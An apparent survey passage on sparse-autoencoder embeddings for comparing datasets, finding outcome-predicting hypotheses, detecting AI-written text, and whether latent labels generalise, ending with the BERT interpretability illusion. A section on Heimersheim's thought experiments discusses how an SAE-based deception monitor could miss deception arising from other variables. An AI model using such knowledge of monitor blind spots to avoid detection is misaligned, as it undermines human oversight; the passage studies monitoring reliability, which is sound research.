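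Latents fire on single tokens, so the toolkit has to combine many vectors into one per document. If $z_{i,t}$ is the firing strength of latent i on token t, the document's entry for that latent is

$$v_i = \max_t z_{i,t}$$

The result is an SAE embedding, a vector in which every entry has a label, such as "mentions of dogs". An ordinary text embedding also turns a document into a vector, and similar documents get similar vectors, but the individual entries have no readable meaning. For most tasks, Jiang and colleagues use only whether each latent fired anywhere in the document.

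Counting a latent as present if it fires anywhere in a document favours long documents. Suppose a latent fires at random on one token in a thousand. It will fire at least once in 18% of 200-token answers and 55% of 800-token answers, so a chatbot that writes longer answers will seem to have more of nearly every property.

### How Grok-4 differed from other chatbots

To compare two datasets, the toolkit computes the share of documents in each on which a latent fires, then subtracts one share from the other. With several datasets, it subtracts the highest share among the other datasets from the target's share, so a property counts only if it is more common in the target than in every other dataset.

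Jiang and colleagues used this method to find out what was distinctive about xAI's Grok-4. They collected its answers to 1,000 chat prompts and those of nine other frontier models of the time. A language model relabelled the 200 latents that differed most between Grok-4 and the other models, and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses. A language-model judge then checked every answer for each hypothesized property.

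Grok-4 offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. The gap was also 46 points for asking the user for more context to clarify a request. The paper's summary gives 20 points for clarifying ambiguities, but its full list gives that figure for disclaimers about reliability. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had no basket, answered it under several interpretations and asked for more context.

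Language models found much the same without an SAE. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between the answers to each prompt, and then either summarised the lists or clustered them. The clustering version also found the offer of further help, with a gap of 46 points, and both versions found that Grok-4 anticipates ambiguities, with gaps of about 18 points. The SAE's hypotheses were more specific and had larger average differences, and finding them took fewer tokens:

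| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a note that it is being evaluated or deployed | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest in the first row because the toolkit reads each answer once and reuses the vector, while the other two methods have to reread the answers for every comparison.

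When the right answer was known, a language model sometimes did better than the SAE. In one test, both had to identify a film genre by comparing descriptions of films in that genre with descriptions of other films. GPT-5 scored 0.90 out of 1 and the SAE scored 0.75. In a similar test on changes of tone, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the SAE scored 0.80. The SAE had an easier task because it could return five latents, while GPT-5 had to give a single sentence.

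### Co-occurrence, clustering and retrieval

The same vectors can show which properties tend to appear together. For each pair of latents, Jiang and colleagues compute the normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

where P is the share of documents on which one latent, or both, fire. The value is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for two that only ever appear together. If each latent fires on 1% of documents and both fire on 0.8%, it is ln 80 divided by −ln 0.008, or 0.91. Many high-scoring pairs are uninteresting, like "dog" and "pet", so the toolkit keeps only pairs whose labels differ in meaning.

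The researchers planted ten Croatian texts full of emojis among 990 texts from the Pile. The toolkit found the link between Croatian and emojis. A language model that read the texts directly found it in only some orderings of the texts. In a larger test, in which 1% of the texts were planted, the language model noticed the Croatian emojis in one batch out of ten, but it noticed a link between baseball and slang in all ten.

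To cluster texts by one aspect, a researcher can keep only the latents whose labels concern that aspect. Latents about reasoning grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by how they were written, for instance with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time, even when the instruction was to group by reasoning style. The SAE's groups were not always distinct. A language model that saw only the group descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right SAE group, compared with 42% to 98% for ordinary embeddings. On Twitter posts with known sentiments and emotions, neither method recovered the categories.

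Retrieval means ranking texts by how well they fit a query. The SAE helps most when the query describes a property that a text has but does not mention. For a query about a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned text about loops and memory faults, while the SAE returned text that repeated itself. The table gives mean average precision, which is 1 if every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one. A language model wrote example phrases for each query to help the ordinary embeddings.

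| Texts | Ordinary embeddings | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Combining the two rankings worked best on five of the six datasets, which suggests that the methods find different texts. The SAE's results also depended on which texts its labels came from (discussed in a later section).

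### Properties that predict an outcome

Often each text in a dataset comes with an outcome, such as the clicks on a headline, and researchers want to know which properties of the text are associated with it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) describes a method for this called HypotheSAEs. It trains a small SAE of roughly a thousand latents on the dataset itself, using one ordinary text embedding per document instead of token activations. A regression with an L1 penalty picks the latents that best predict the outcome, and GPT-4o labels them. Each label is then a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

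When the goal is to describe a dataset of restaurant reviews, training an SAE only on restaurant reviews is an advantage, because its latents represent distinctions within reviews. The same SAE would be poorly suited to interpreting a language model.

Movva and colleagues also work out how much a faulty label can cost. Let Z be 1 if the latent fires on a text, Ẑ be 1 if the label applies, and Y be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation score $S(Z)$ is the difference in average outcome between texts with Z = 1 and texts with Z = 0. They prove that

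$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Suppose the latent separates outcomes by 0.30, the label has recall and precision of at least 0.9, and both latent and label are absent from 95% of texts. The label then separates outcomes by at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.19. But in the headline data, 14 of the 15 significant hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.16. For separations that small, the bound guarantees almost nothing unless the label is nearly perfect, so the label itself needs to be tested on new documents.

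HypotheSAEs produced 20 hypotheses each for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of these 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant on held-out documents, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. NLParam, which has a language model check its hypotheses against every training text, cost $69.92 and took 15 hours, even with a smaller sample. BERTopic, which clusters embeddings into topics, cost $0.19 but produced fewer significant hypotheses.

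Some of the hypotheses also added to earlier research. A classic study of the speeches listed 300 short phrases typical of either party. In a larger run of HypotheSAEs, 33 hypotheses were significant, and 28 of them still helped predict the speaker's party when the regression included those phrases. For example, the phrase list shows that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, and the matching hypothesis adds that they were criticising the companies.

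In *Position*, the same five researchers give HypotheSAEs as one of two examples of the open-ended discovery for which they recommend SAEs.

### Detecting AI-written text

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to telling AI-written text from human text. Their detectors run a document through Gemma 2 2B and its SAEs at four layers, and take each latent's maximum activation over the tokens. The researchers discard every latent whose label scores below 0.7 on a test of how well it predicts how strongly the latent fires. A simple classifier then weighs the remaining latents, so a teacher or editor can see which labelled properties led to a verdict.

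The table compares F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 for a perfect detector. COLING and RAID are public collections of human and AI text.

| Detector | Familiar text (COLING) | Unfamiliar text (COLING) | Unfamiliar text (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector, without SAEs | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Labelled latents of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
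| Labelled latents of the original Gemma | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| The same, with SAEs fine-tuned on the COLING texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

Fine-tuning Gemma itself gave the best scores on familiar text. On the unfamiliar COLING texts, however, both detectors built on the original Gemma did better than the two built on the fine-tuned one. Dugan and colleagues suspect the original model had learnt in pretraining what AI text looks like.

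Every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained was almost perfect on academic peer reviews, including one that used only features such as punctuation and parts of speech. They took this as a sign that the benchmark contained giveaways, and the labels helped to find some. A latent for double colons after bold headings fired on 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another, for "seem" or "seems" in a reviewer's opinion, fired on 59,993 reviews by people and 1,133 by AI. The use of "seem" may reflect how people hedge, but the double colons could easily come from the prompts used to build the benchmark. Dugan and colleagues would let an auditor decide which properties a detector may use.

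### From a difference to a finding

Each of these results is a claim that a property is more common in one set of texts than in another, or that it is associated with some outcome. None shows that a language model uses the property. In the Grok-4 comparison, every activation came from Llama, and the 1,000 chat prompts are weak evidence about how Grok-4 behaves on other tasks. To show that their detectors relied on the labelled properties, Dugan and colleagues had to run a separate experiment in which a language model rewrote documents to remove one property at a time. The effect of each removal on the detector's verdict had a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.81 with the importance the detector gave the property.

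Some errors in a label matter less when the label is used only to describe a dataset. Dugan and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", in a dataset where "Tom" always follows "Hello". The label "Tom" is wrong about the latent because it leaves out the "Hello" condition, but it still gives the right count for every document in that dataset.

Chance is a more serious problem. With 61,521 labelled latents, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 3,000 of them even if both datasets came from the same source. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to about 0.0000008. Movva and colleagues avoid such a strict threshold by choosing and labelling latents on one part of the data and testing only the resulting 20 hypotheses on the rest, so their threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured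 Data* (2025) instead treats all the latents of an SAE trained on an outside corpus as hypotheses and recommends formal tests designed for many variables.

In the Grok-4 comparison, the judge tested the hypotheses on the same answers used to generate them, and any difference above one percentage point counted as valid. For a property found in about 10% of 1,000 answers from each of two models, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. A 46-point gap is far larger than that, but the 1.2-point gap reported for sarcastic agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro may well be due to chance.

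A held-out split does not remove confounding, since a pattern caused by a confounding variable will appear in both halves. If steakhouses get higher ratings than cafés, mentions of steak will predict high ratings in any sample of the reviews. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for variables the researcher names when choosing latents. These could include the type of restaurant.

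Someone also has to reread the documents to find out why two latents appear together. In the Pile, latents for questions and answers often appeared with latents for software, and the texts turned out to be in the style of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Other pairs appear together only because both latents fire on the same word and one has a poor label.

Jiang and colleagues found an odder correlation in the data used to fine-tune the open model Tulu-3, where prompts about maths often occurred with "hope" in the responses. Many of the maths answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". To test whether the model had learned to produce this sentence, they gave Tulu-3 new prompts. It did so mostly for problems that had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even for programming problems.

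## Four meanings of "the features describe only the dataset"

A researcher who wants to explain how a language model works, or to watch for deception in its future answers, needs the latents and labels to hold on text that wasn't used to make them, while someone describing a dataset does not. The usual objection is that the features describe only the dataset. People mean at least four things by this, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to the others.

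| Claim | What goes wrong | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The dictionary has no latent for a concept that was rare in the SAE's training text | A latent in that dictionary that fires on the concept and on little else |
| Label scope | The label fits the latent's firings in one corpus but not in another | Equally high precision and recall for the label in the second corpus |
| Detection scope | The latent tracks a concept in one corpus, but in another it misses the concept or fires on other things | Equally good detection in the second corpus, judged against human decisions about where the concept occurs |
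| Data artefact | The latent reflects a pattern in the text that the language model does not use | An experiment in which the model's later computation treats the latent's direction differently from comparable made-up directions |

The London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary are an example of omission. A probe trained on examples of a missing borough helps to check whether the model represents that borough at the layer in question. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the borough there, in which case nothing is missing from the dictionary.

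The "stop" latent that also fires on "break" in programs illustrates label scope. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Gemma 2 2B, where a rule for the letter "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. Researchers had seen labels for neurons in Google's BERT model fail this way years earlier, as the next section describes.

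Detection scope is easy to confuse with label scope, but changing a latent's label doesn't change what it detects. Suppose a latent fires on complaints in restaurant reviews but not in legal letters. Changing its label from "complaints" to "complaints about restaurants" makes the label accurate, but the latent still can't be used to find complaints in legal letters.

A latent can also be a data artefact and still be a good detector. If legal text always has a formal tone and numbered clauses, a latent for that combination could find legal text in any corpus, even if the model has no single variable for "legal". Conversely, the model may rely heavily on a latent whose label is wrong, so a low score on a new corpus is evidence against the label or the detector, but it doesn't show that the model makes no use of the latent.

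### Heimersheim's thought experiments

The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim is mainly worried about data artefacts. In a forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, he says he wants features to be a property of the model's weights that someone could recognise without the full dataset. Toy models of superposition meet this standard because their weights visibly line up with the feature directions, and SAEs recover those directions. But the toy models' only task is to compress features, which is close to what an SAE does. A language model has a different task, so the best way to compress its activations may not match the variables it computes with. Heimersheim says he is worried about this but not confident.

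He proposes a test in which someone receives five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to tell which are real. They may use a single prompt, but not the dataset. If nobody can do it, the real features differ from the made-up ones only in how well they summarise the data.

His first example is a language model trained on the Pile without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to find latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its objective style. He argues that these would not be features of the model, because its training data did not contain these concepts and so it learned no dedicated direction for them.

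The example is weaker than it looks, because a model trained on the Pile without Wikipedia can still learn most of Wikipedia's style from the remaining text. That text includes academic papers and ordinary web pages, which contain plenty of citations and neutral prose. A latent for objective style might therefore match a real variable that the model learnt from them.

The general mechanism is sound, however, and a small calculation shows how it could work. Suppose the model stores formal tone, reference numbers and biographical dates along three perpendicular directions, and all three are present at strength 1 in Wikipedia text. An SAE can reconstruct these activations perfectly with three latents, with a total firing strength of 3, or with one latent that points midway between the three directions, with a strength of √3, or about 1.73. The L1 penalty is lower for the single latent. The SAE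 then learns a "Wikipedia" latent because the three properties occur together in its training text, although the model stores them separately. Reconstructing text in which they often occur apart would require separate latents.

Adding the "Wikipedia" direction to the model's activations would change its output, because the direction contains three variables that the model uses. A change in output is therefore not enough to show that the latent is one of the model's own variables, or to refute the claim that it describes only the dataset. This is why the comparison with made-up directions matters.

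Heimersheim's other example is about monitoring. An SAE trained on a language model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk finds a latent that matches "strategic deception" in those games. The model's deception comes from a more general variable, say "power dynamics", not from a variable for strategic deception, and the deceptive moves in these games happen to cluster in one direction. Someone who uses the latent to detect deception will miss deception elsewhere that comes from the same general variable.

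The alarm in this story fails because it misses some kinds of deception, and a data artefact is only one possible cause. A model could have a real variable for bluffing in board games, use it constantly, and have different variables for lying to a customer. An alarm built on the bluffing variable would fail in the same way. The model's own variable may not make a better alarm either, since "power dynamics" would presumably also fire on an honest history of the Roman Senate. Heimersheim allows for this by suggesting "power dynamics" together with other features. The example makes it plausible that knowing the model's variables would help in choosing a detector, but it doesn't show that such variables always generalise or that artefacts never do.

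Heimersheim says it is fine for an SAE to miss a feature, because the feature still exists in the model. He objects to an SAE finding a feature "only because this concept is common in the dataset". Training the SAE on exactly the model's training data would not settle the matter for him, because the model is likely, but not certain, to use a concept that is common in that data.

Omissions from a dictionary don't affect whether the latents it contains are real, but they matter for a monitor, which won't flag a rare kind of deception if the dictionary has no latent for it. Heimersheim seems to accept this in *StefanHex's Shortform*, a thread of notes under his forum name, where he writes that listing a model's active features could give substantial confidence in its alignment, provided the list is complete.

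The same thread describes two experiments that are relevant to data artefacts. In one, Heimersheim applied K-means clustering to activations from Pythia-70M. This method sorts the activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average, without assuming that activations are sums of features. It explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, while better SAEs often exceed 90%. He considers the result neutral about SAEs, but it means that high explained variance is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the variables the model uses.

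The other experiment comes closer to the test with five real and five made-up features. A researcher whom Heimersheim mentors pushed activations in various directions and measured how strongly the model responded. They summarised the responses with a number p, which is 2 if the model gives a direction no special treatment. For directions such as those of SAE latents, p was 2.3, while the model gave no special treatment to random directions or principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). SAE directions are therefore probably not arbitrary. But Heimersheim suspects that true features would have a higher p. A high p doesn't prove that a direction is a true feature either, because a direct search for directions with high p turned up pathological ones. A commenter in the StefanHex thread expected such methods to pick up a useful signal without matching the model's true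 features one to one.

### How far an error rate carries over

Label scope and detection scope both concern how often two things disagree, so it is possible to say exactly how much a test on one text implies about another. Let D be the tested text, T the new text, and E the event that the label and the latent's firing disagree on a passage. Then

$$\Pr_T[E] \le \Pr_D[E] + \mathrm{TV}(D, T)$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and T give to any one event. If the label is wrong on 2% of passages in D and the distance is 0.1, the label is wrong on at most 12% of passages in T.

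This bound is reassuring only when the two texts are very similar. A reader can nearly always tell a web page from a computer program, so the distance between a web corpus and a collection of programs is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 100%. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the label may be wrong on every passage in T that is of a kind not found in D.

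A detector can also have a low overall error rate and still be useless, because most concepts are rare. The table compares one latent's performance on two texts. The latent fires on every instance of a concept and occasionally on something else. The concept is 100 times rarer in T than in the other text.

| Per million tokens | Text D | Text T |
|---|---|---|
| True firings | 1,000 | 10 |
| False firings | 50 | 50 |
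| Precision | 95% | 17% |

Nothing about the latent has changed. The rate at which it disagrees with the concept is 50 per million tokens in both texts, and the total variation distance between them can be as small as about 0.001. Yet five out of six firings in T are false alarms. In general, if the latent has recall r, fires falsely on a share q of the tokens without the concept, and the concept occurs on a share p of all tokens, then

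$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + q(1-p)}$$

A fall in precision on new text may therefore result from a change in p alone. To show that the latent itself behaves differently there, researchers have to measure r and q separately. Either can change, and q, for instance, will rise if T contains more text that resembles the concept without being an instance of it.

### Fitting the data and fitting the space around it

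Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically, in activation space. They treat a concept as a set C of activations, such as all those from tokens about dogs. A latent fires on a region N of activations. How well C and N match depends on which part of activation space one examines.

In this framework, a latent detects a concept if it fires on all of C, whatever else it fires on. It separates the concept if, in addition, it fires on no other activation in the data. Approximation is stricter and concerns the whole activation space, including parts where the data has no points. Write C △ N for the activations that belong to one set but not the other, μ for the distribution of activations in the data, and ν for a distribution that can extend beyond it. The two errors are

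$$e_{\text{sep}} = \mu(C \,\triangle\, N), \qquad e_{\text{app}} = \nu(C \,\triangle\, N)$$

A latent in two dimensions might fire whenever the first entry of the activation exceeds 2. If the concept's activations in the dataset are (3, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 1), and the others are (0, 0) and (1, 2), the latent separates the concept perfectly. But if new text on an unrelated subject produces the activation (10, −8), the latent also fires strongly on that text. This happens because a ReLU latent fires on every activation on one side of a flat boundary, however far from the boundary it is.

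Researchers can mark off a smaller region by counting the concept as present only when several latents all fire. Zhang and colleagues prove that such combinations can approximate a concept as closely as desired only if its set is convex (has no dents or holes), ignoring differences to which ν gives no weight. One latent can separate a concept from the rest of the data only if the smallest convex shapes around the two groups do not touch. These results show what some choice of weights could achieve, but they don't guarantee that training will find those weights.

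A small approximation error ensures a small separation error only if ν gives enough weight to the data. If half of ν comes from the data and half from new activations, the separation error is at most twice the approximation error. But a latent that is perfect on the data can still be wrong on every new activation. If ν gives no weight to the concept's own activations, even a latent that never fires has an approximation error of zero.

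Approximation does not quite address detection scope, because the set C contains only activations from the data domain and firing anywhere else counts as an error. If C contains the complaints in restaurant reviews, a latent that also fires on a complaint in a legal letter gets a worse score, although a general complaint detector should fire there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that approximation is relevant to anomaly detection, where the aim is for latents not to fire on unfamiliar input. To test whether a latent also tracks complaints in legal letters, someone would have to label those complaints and add them to C.

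A TopK latent can also fail by becoming inactive on new text because other latents score higher there, even if its own score is unchanged. Its region can consist of several separate pieces, which is why most of the framework's theorems cover only ReLU latents.

### When a sparse rule extends to new text

People and trained classifiers generalise better than would be easy to explain if a perfect score on one text guaranteed nothing about any other. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) look for conditions under which such a guarantee holds. They start from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. If "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that, every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "emeralds are green".

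The same puzzle applies to labels. If each firing in a web corpus fits the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", it fits the label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't', and 'break' in programs" just as well.

Aaronson and colleagues favour rules that depend on few features. In their model of the puzzle, an object has two features, the time and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends only on the kind of stone, while the "grue" rule also depends on the time. Goodman answered such arguments by pointing out that people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (its opposite) would find "green" the complicated idea. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that experience comes already divided into distinguished features.

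Their theorem concerns a true rule f and a learnt rule h, each of which depends on at most k of n features. Let A be the set of features that f or h depends on. Suppose h agrees with f on all of m training examples from D, where m is of the order of

$$\frac{d + k \log n}{\varepsilon}$$

and d measures how flexible the rules are. Then, with high probability, h is wrong on at most a share ε of D. It is also wrong on at most a share ε of any T in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in D. The other features can differ in any way at all, so the guarantee can hold even when the total variation distance between D and T is 1. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs that ignores the top-left pixel will work just as well if that pixel is always red in training and always yellow afterwards.

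The distributions on A don't have to be identical. It is enough that, for every event E that concerns only the features in A and has a probability of at least ε in T,

$$\frac{\Pr_D[E]}{\Pr_T[E]} \ge r$$

This requires roughly 1/r times as many examples. With r = 0.1, any combination of these features that makes up 5% of T must make up at least 0.5% of D.

The condition has to cover the features used by the learnt rule h as well as those used by the true rule f. Suppose f = x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in training. If h returns x₁ when x₂ is 0 and the opposite value when x₂ is 1, it fits every training example. But if x₂ is always 1 in the new text, h is always wrong there.

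The "stop" latent fails the condition for a similar reason. Here f is the latent's firing and h is the label. The firing depends partly on whether the text is a program, which is almost never true in a web corpus and always true in a collection of programs. The two corpora therefore barely overlap on a feature that affects the firing, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If the firing did not depend on whether the text was a program, this difference between the corpora would not matter.

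It is doubtful that SAE latents meet the theorem's conditions in general. The theorem requires each rule to depend on few inputs, but a latent normally depends on every entry of the activation. The word "sparse" in the name means that few latents fire on each token.

Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for rules that depend on only a few directions in the input space, which suits SAEs better. Whether a ReLU latent fires depends on only one direction, its encoder row. If the concept also depends on only a few directions, the condition is that activations from the two texts overlap when projected onto the latent's and the concept's directions together. Researchers can compare a latent's scores on two corpora, but they usually don't know the concept's directions, so they can check only part of the condition.

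Even that part can fail, because new text can push a latent beyond the range in which anyone has checked its label, as SAEExplainer's passage did with the Dart latent. A single such passage does no harm, because events rarer than ε don't count in the theorem. The condition is even stricter for TopK latents. Other latents can keep them from activating, so the two texts may have to overlap across the whole activation space.

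The theorem also assumes that h agrees with f on labelled examples. SAE training uses none, so researchers would have to supply them and check the latent against them afterwards. This is valid because the guarantee covers every permitted rule that fits the examples, however it was found.

To illustrate their argument, Aaronson and colleagues trained classifiers on US census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on data from Texas. With about 100 input features, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 features, it was 87.6% on Californians but 77.3% on Texans. They present this as an association because they could not observe which features determine income. The result supports using few inputs. Researchers can limit the number of inputs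 to a probe built on SAE latents, but not to the latents themselves.

Real latents rarely match a concept perfectly, so the version for imperfect rules is the more relevant one. If h has the lowest error on the training examples among the permitted rules, and there are enough examples, then

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \frac{\mathrm{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \varepsilon$$

Here opt is the lowest error that any permitted rule achieves on D, and λ is the lowest sum of errors on D and T that a single rule achieves. With opt = 0.02, λ = 0.05, r = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the error on T is at most 15%. But λ is small only if a single rule tracks the concept well in both texts. The dispute about detection scope is over whether any latent does so, and answering that requires labelled examples from T.

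## Whether a label holds on another body of text

The earliest evidence on whether labels hold across datasets comes from neurons. Two years before the SAE papers of 2023, a team at Google found a neuron whose meaning was equally clear in three corpora but different in each.

### The BERT interpretability illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked whether single neurons in BERT stand for things a person can recognise. BERT is a Google language model from 2018 that turns sentences into vectors and does not write text. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through it, from four corpora:

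- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 other samples of Wikipedia text
- 198,085 sentences from online novels.

For each sentence, they kept the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence. A neuron here is one of the 768 positions. They interpreted each neuron by reading the ten sentences in a corpus that gave it the highest values.

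For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from the question-answering passages opened with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had read only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles", and reading more of them would probably not have changed that label.

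To see how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether at least three shared a property. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (which mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions), or random sentences. Annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. Two annotators judged each set.

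| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

After the researchers merged patterns that meant the same thing, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. A neuron with one stable meaning would have one. Part of the excess may not come from changing the corpus, because a single set of ten could contain several patterns. The sample was also small, with five to eight neuron sets from each corpus.

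The result for random directions is more troubling than the one for neuron 221. The top sentences for a random direction showed a pattern as often as those for a neuron did, even though we have no reason to think BERT uses random directions. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction.

### Why the patterns appeared and then changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. A simple linear classifier could use BERT's vectors to identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. The top sentences along any direction therefore come from a different region of the space in each corpus, and there is little reason to expect them to resemble one another.

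This explains why the pattern changes, but not why there is a pattern at all. The team attributes that to local coherence. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a subject. To test this, the team took the top sentences for a direction and compared the similarities among them with the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. The overlap between these two sets of similarities, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But both scores are very low, so the test is better evidence that local coherence contributes to the patterns than for the team's conclusion that it explains most of them.

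The third cause is the annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns probably depended on who was reading.

A few odd sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, did so for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing these questions, or even the furthest 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

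Another possible cause is that some of the "top" patterns describe sentences that would have ranked well down the list if the corpora had been pooled. For each neuron and each pair of corpora, the researchers compared the range of the top ten values in one corpus with the range in the other. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence in one corpus scored higher than every top-ten sentence in the other.

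### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The study separates three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction that works everywhere, so moving along it from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about, for example, mathematics. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no path through the space leads steadily towards it.

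A label based on a dataset-level concept is what the previous section called a failure of label scope.

Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated how common each kind of direction is by counting words. They sorted the sentences in a corpus by a neuron's value, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. They did this for every neuron and for 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in each corpus.

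| Corpora in which the word had a steady trend | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One particular corpus | 23% to 30% |
| Two particular corpora | 7% to 11% |
| Three particular corpora | 3% to 4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five numbers in random order rise or fall steadily with a probability of 2/120, or 1.7%, and the trends within one corpus are therefore mostly real. Those that hold in all four corpora are also mostly real, since this would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million pairs. BERT has global directions, mainly for common words such as "can", "if" and "she". But only 6% to 8% of the trends in any one corpus also held in the other three.

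That is probably too pessimistic. A word that appears 100 times in a corpus appears about 20 times in each group, and counts that small can easily put two neighbouring groups in the wrong order. One such error in one corpus is enough to disqualify a real global trend. Word counts also measure concepts only roughly, since a neuron could respond to sadness in all four corpora while the words for it differ between novels and Wikipedia.

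### Objections to the BERT study

One objection is that the ten sentences that most activate a neuron are a poor guide to what it does, whether a study uses one corpus or four. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes the general case. It puts 18 ways of scoring a label into one mathematical framework and shows that checking whether a label fits the inputs with the highest activations measures only recall.

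Their example is a neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the label applies, divided by the number where at least one is true.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
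| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a feature responds to pets, recall can be just as high for the label "animal" as for "pet", and precision can be just as high for "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues designed two sanity checks to catch this problem. One randomly deletes half of a correct label's positive cases, and the other adds false ones. A usable score should fall in both checks, but only five of the 18 scores passed, including IoU, F1 and the ordinary correlation coefficient. Recall failed, as did correlation measured on a mixture of top-ranked and random passages, which is a common way to score labels for language models.

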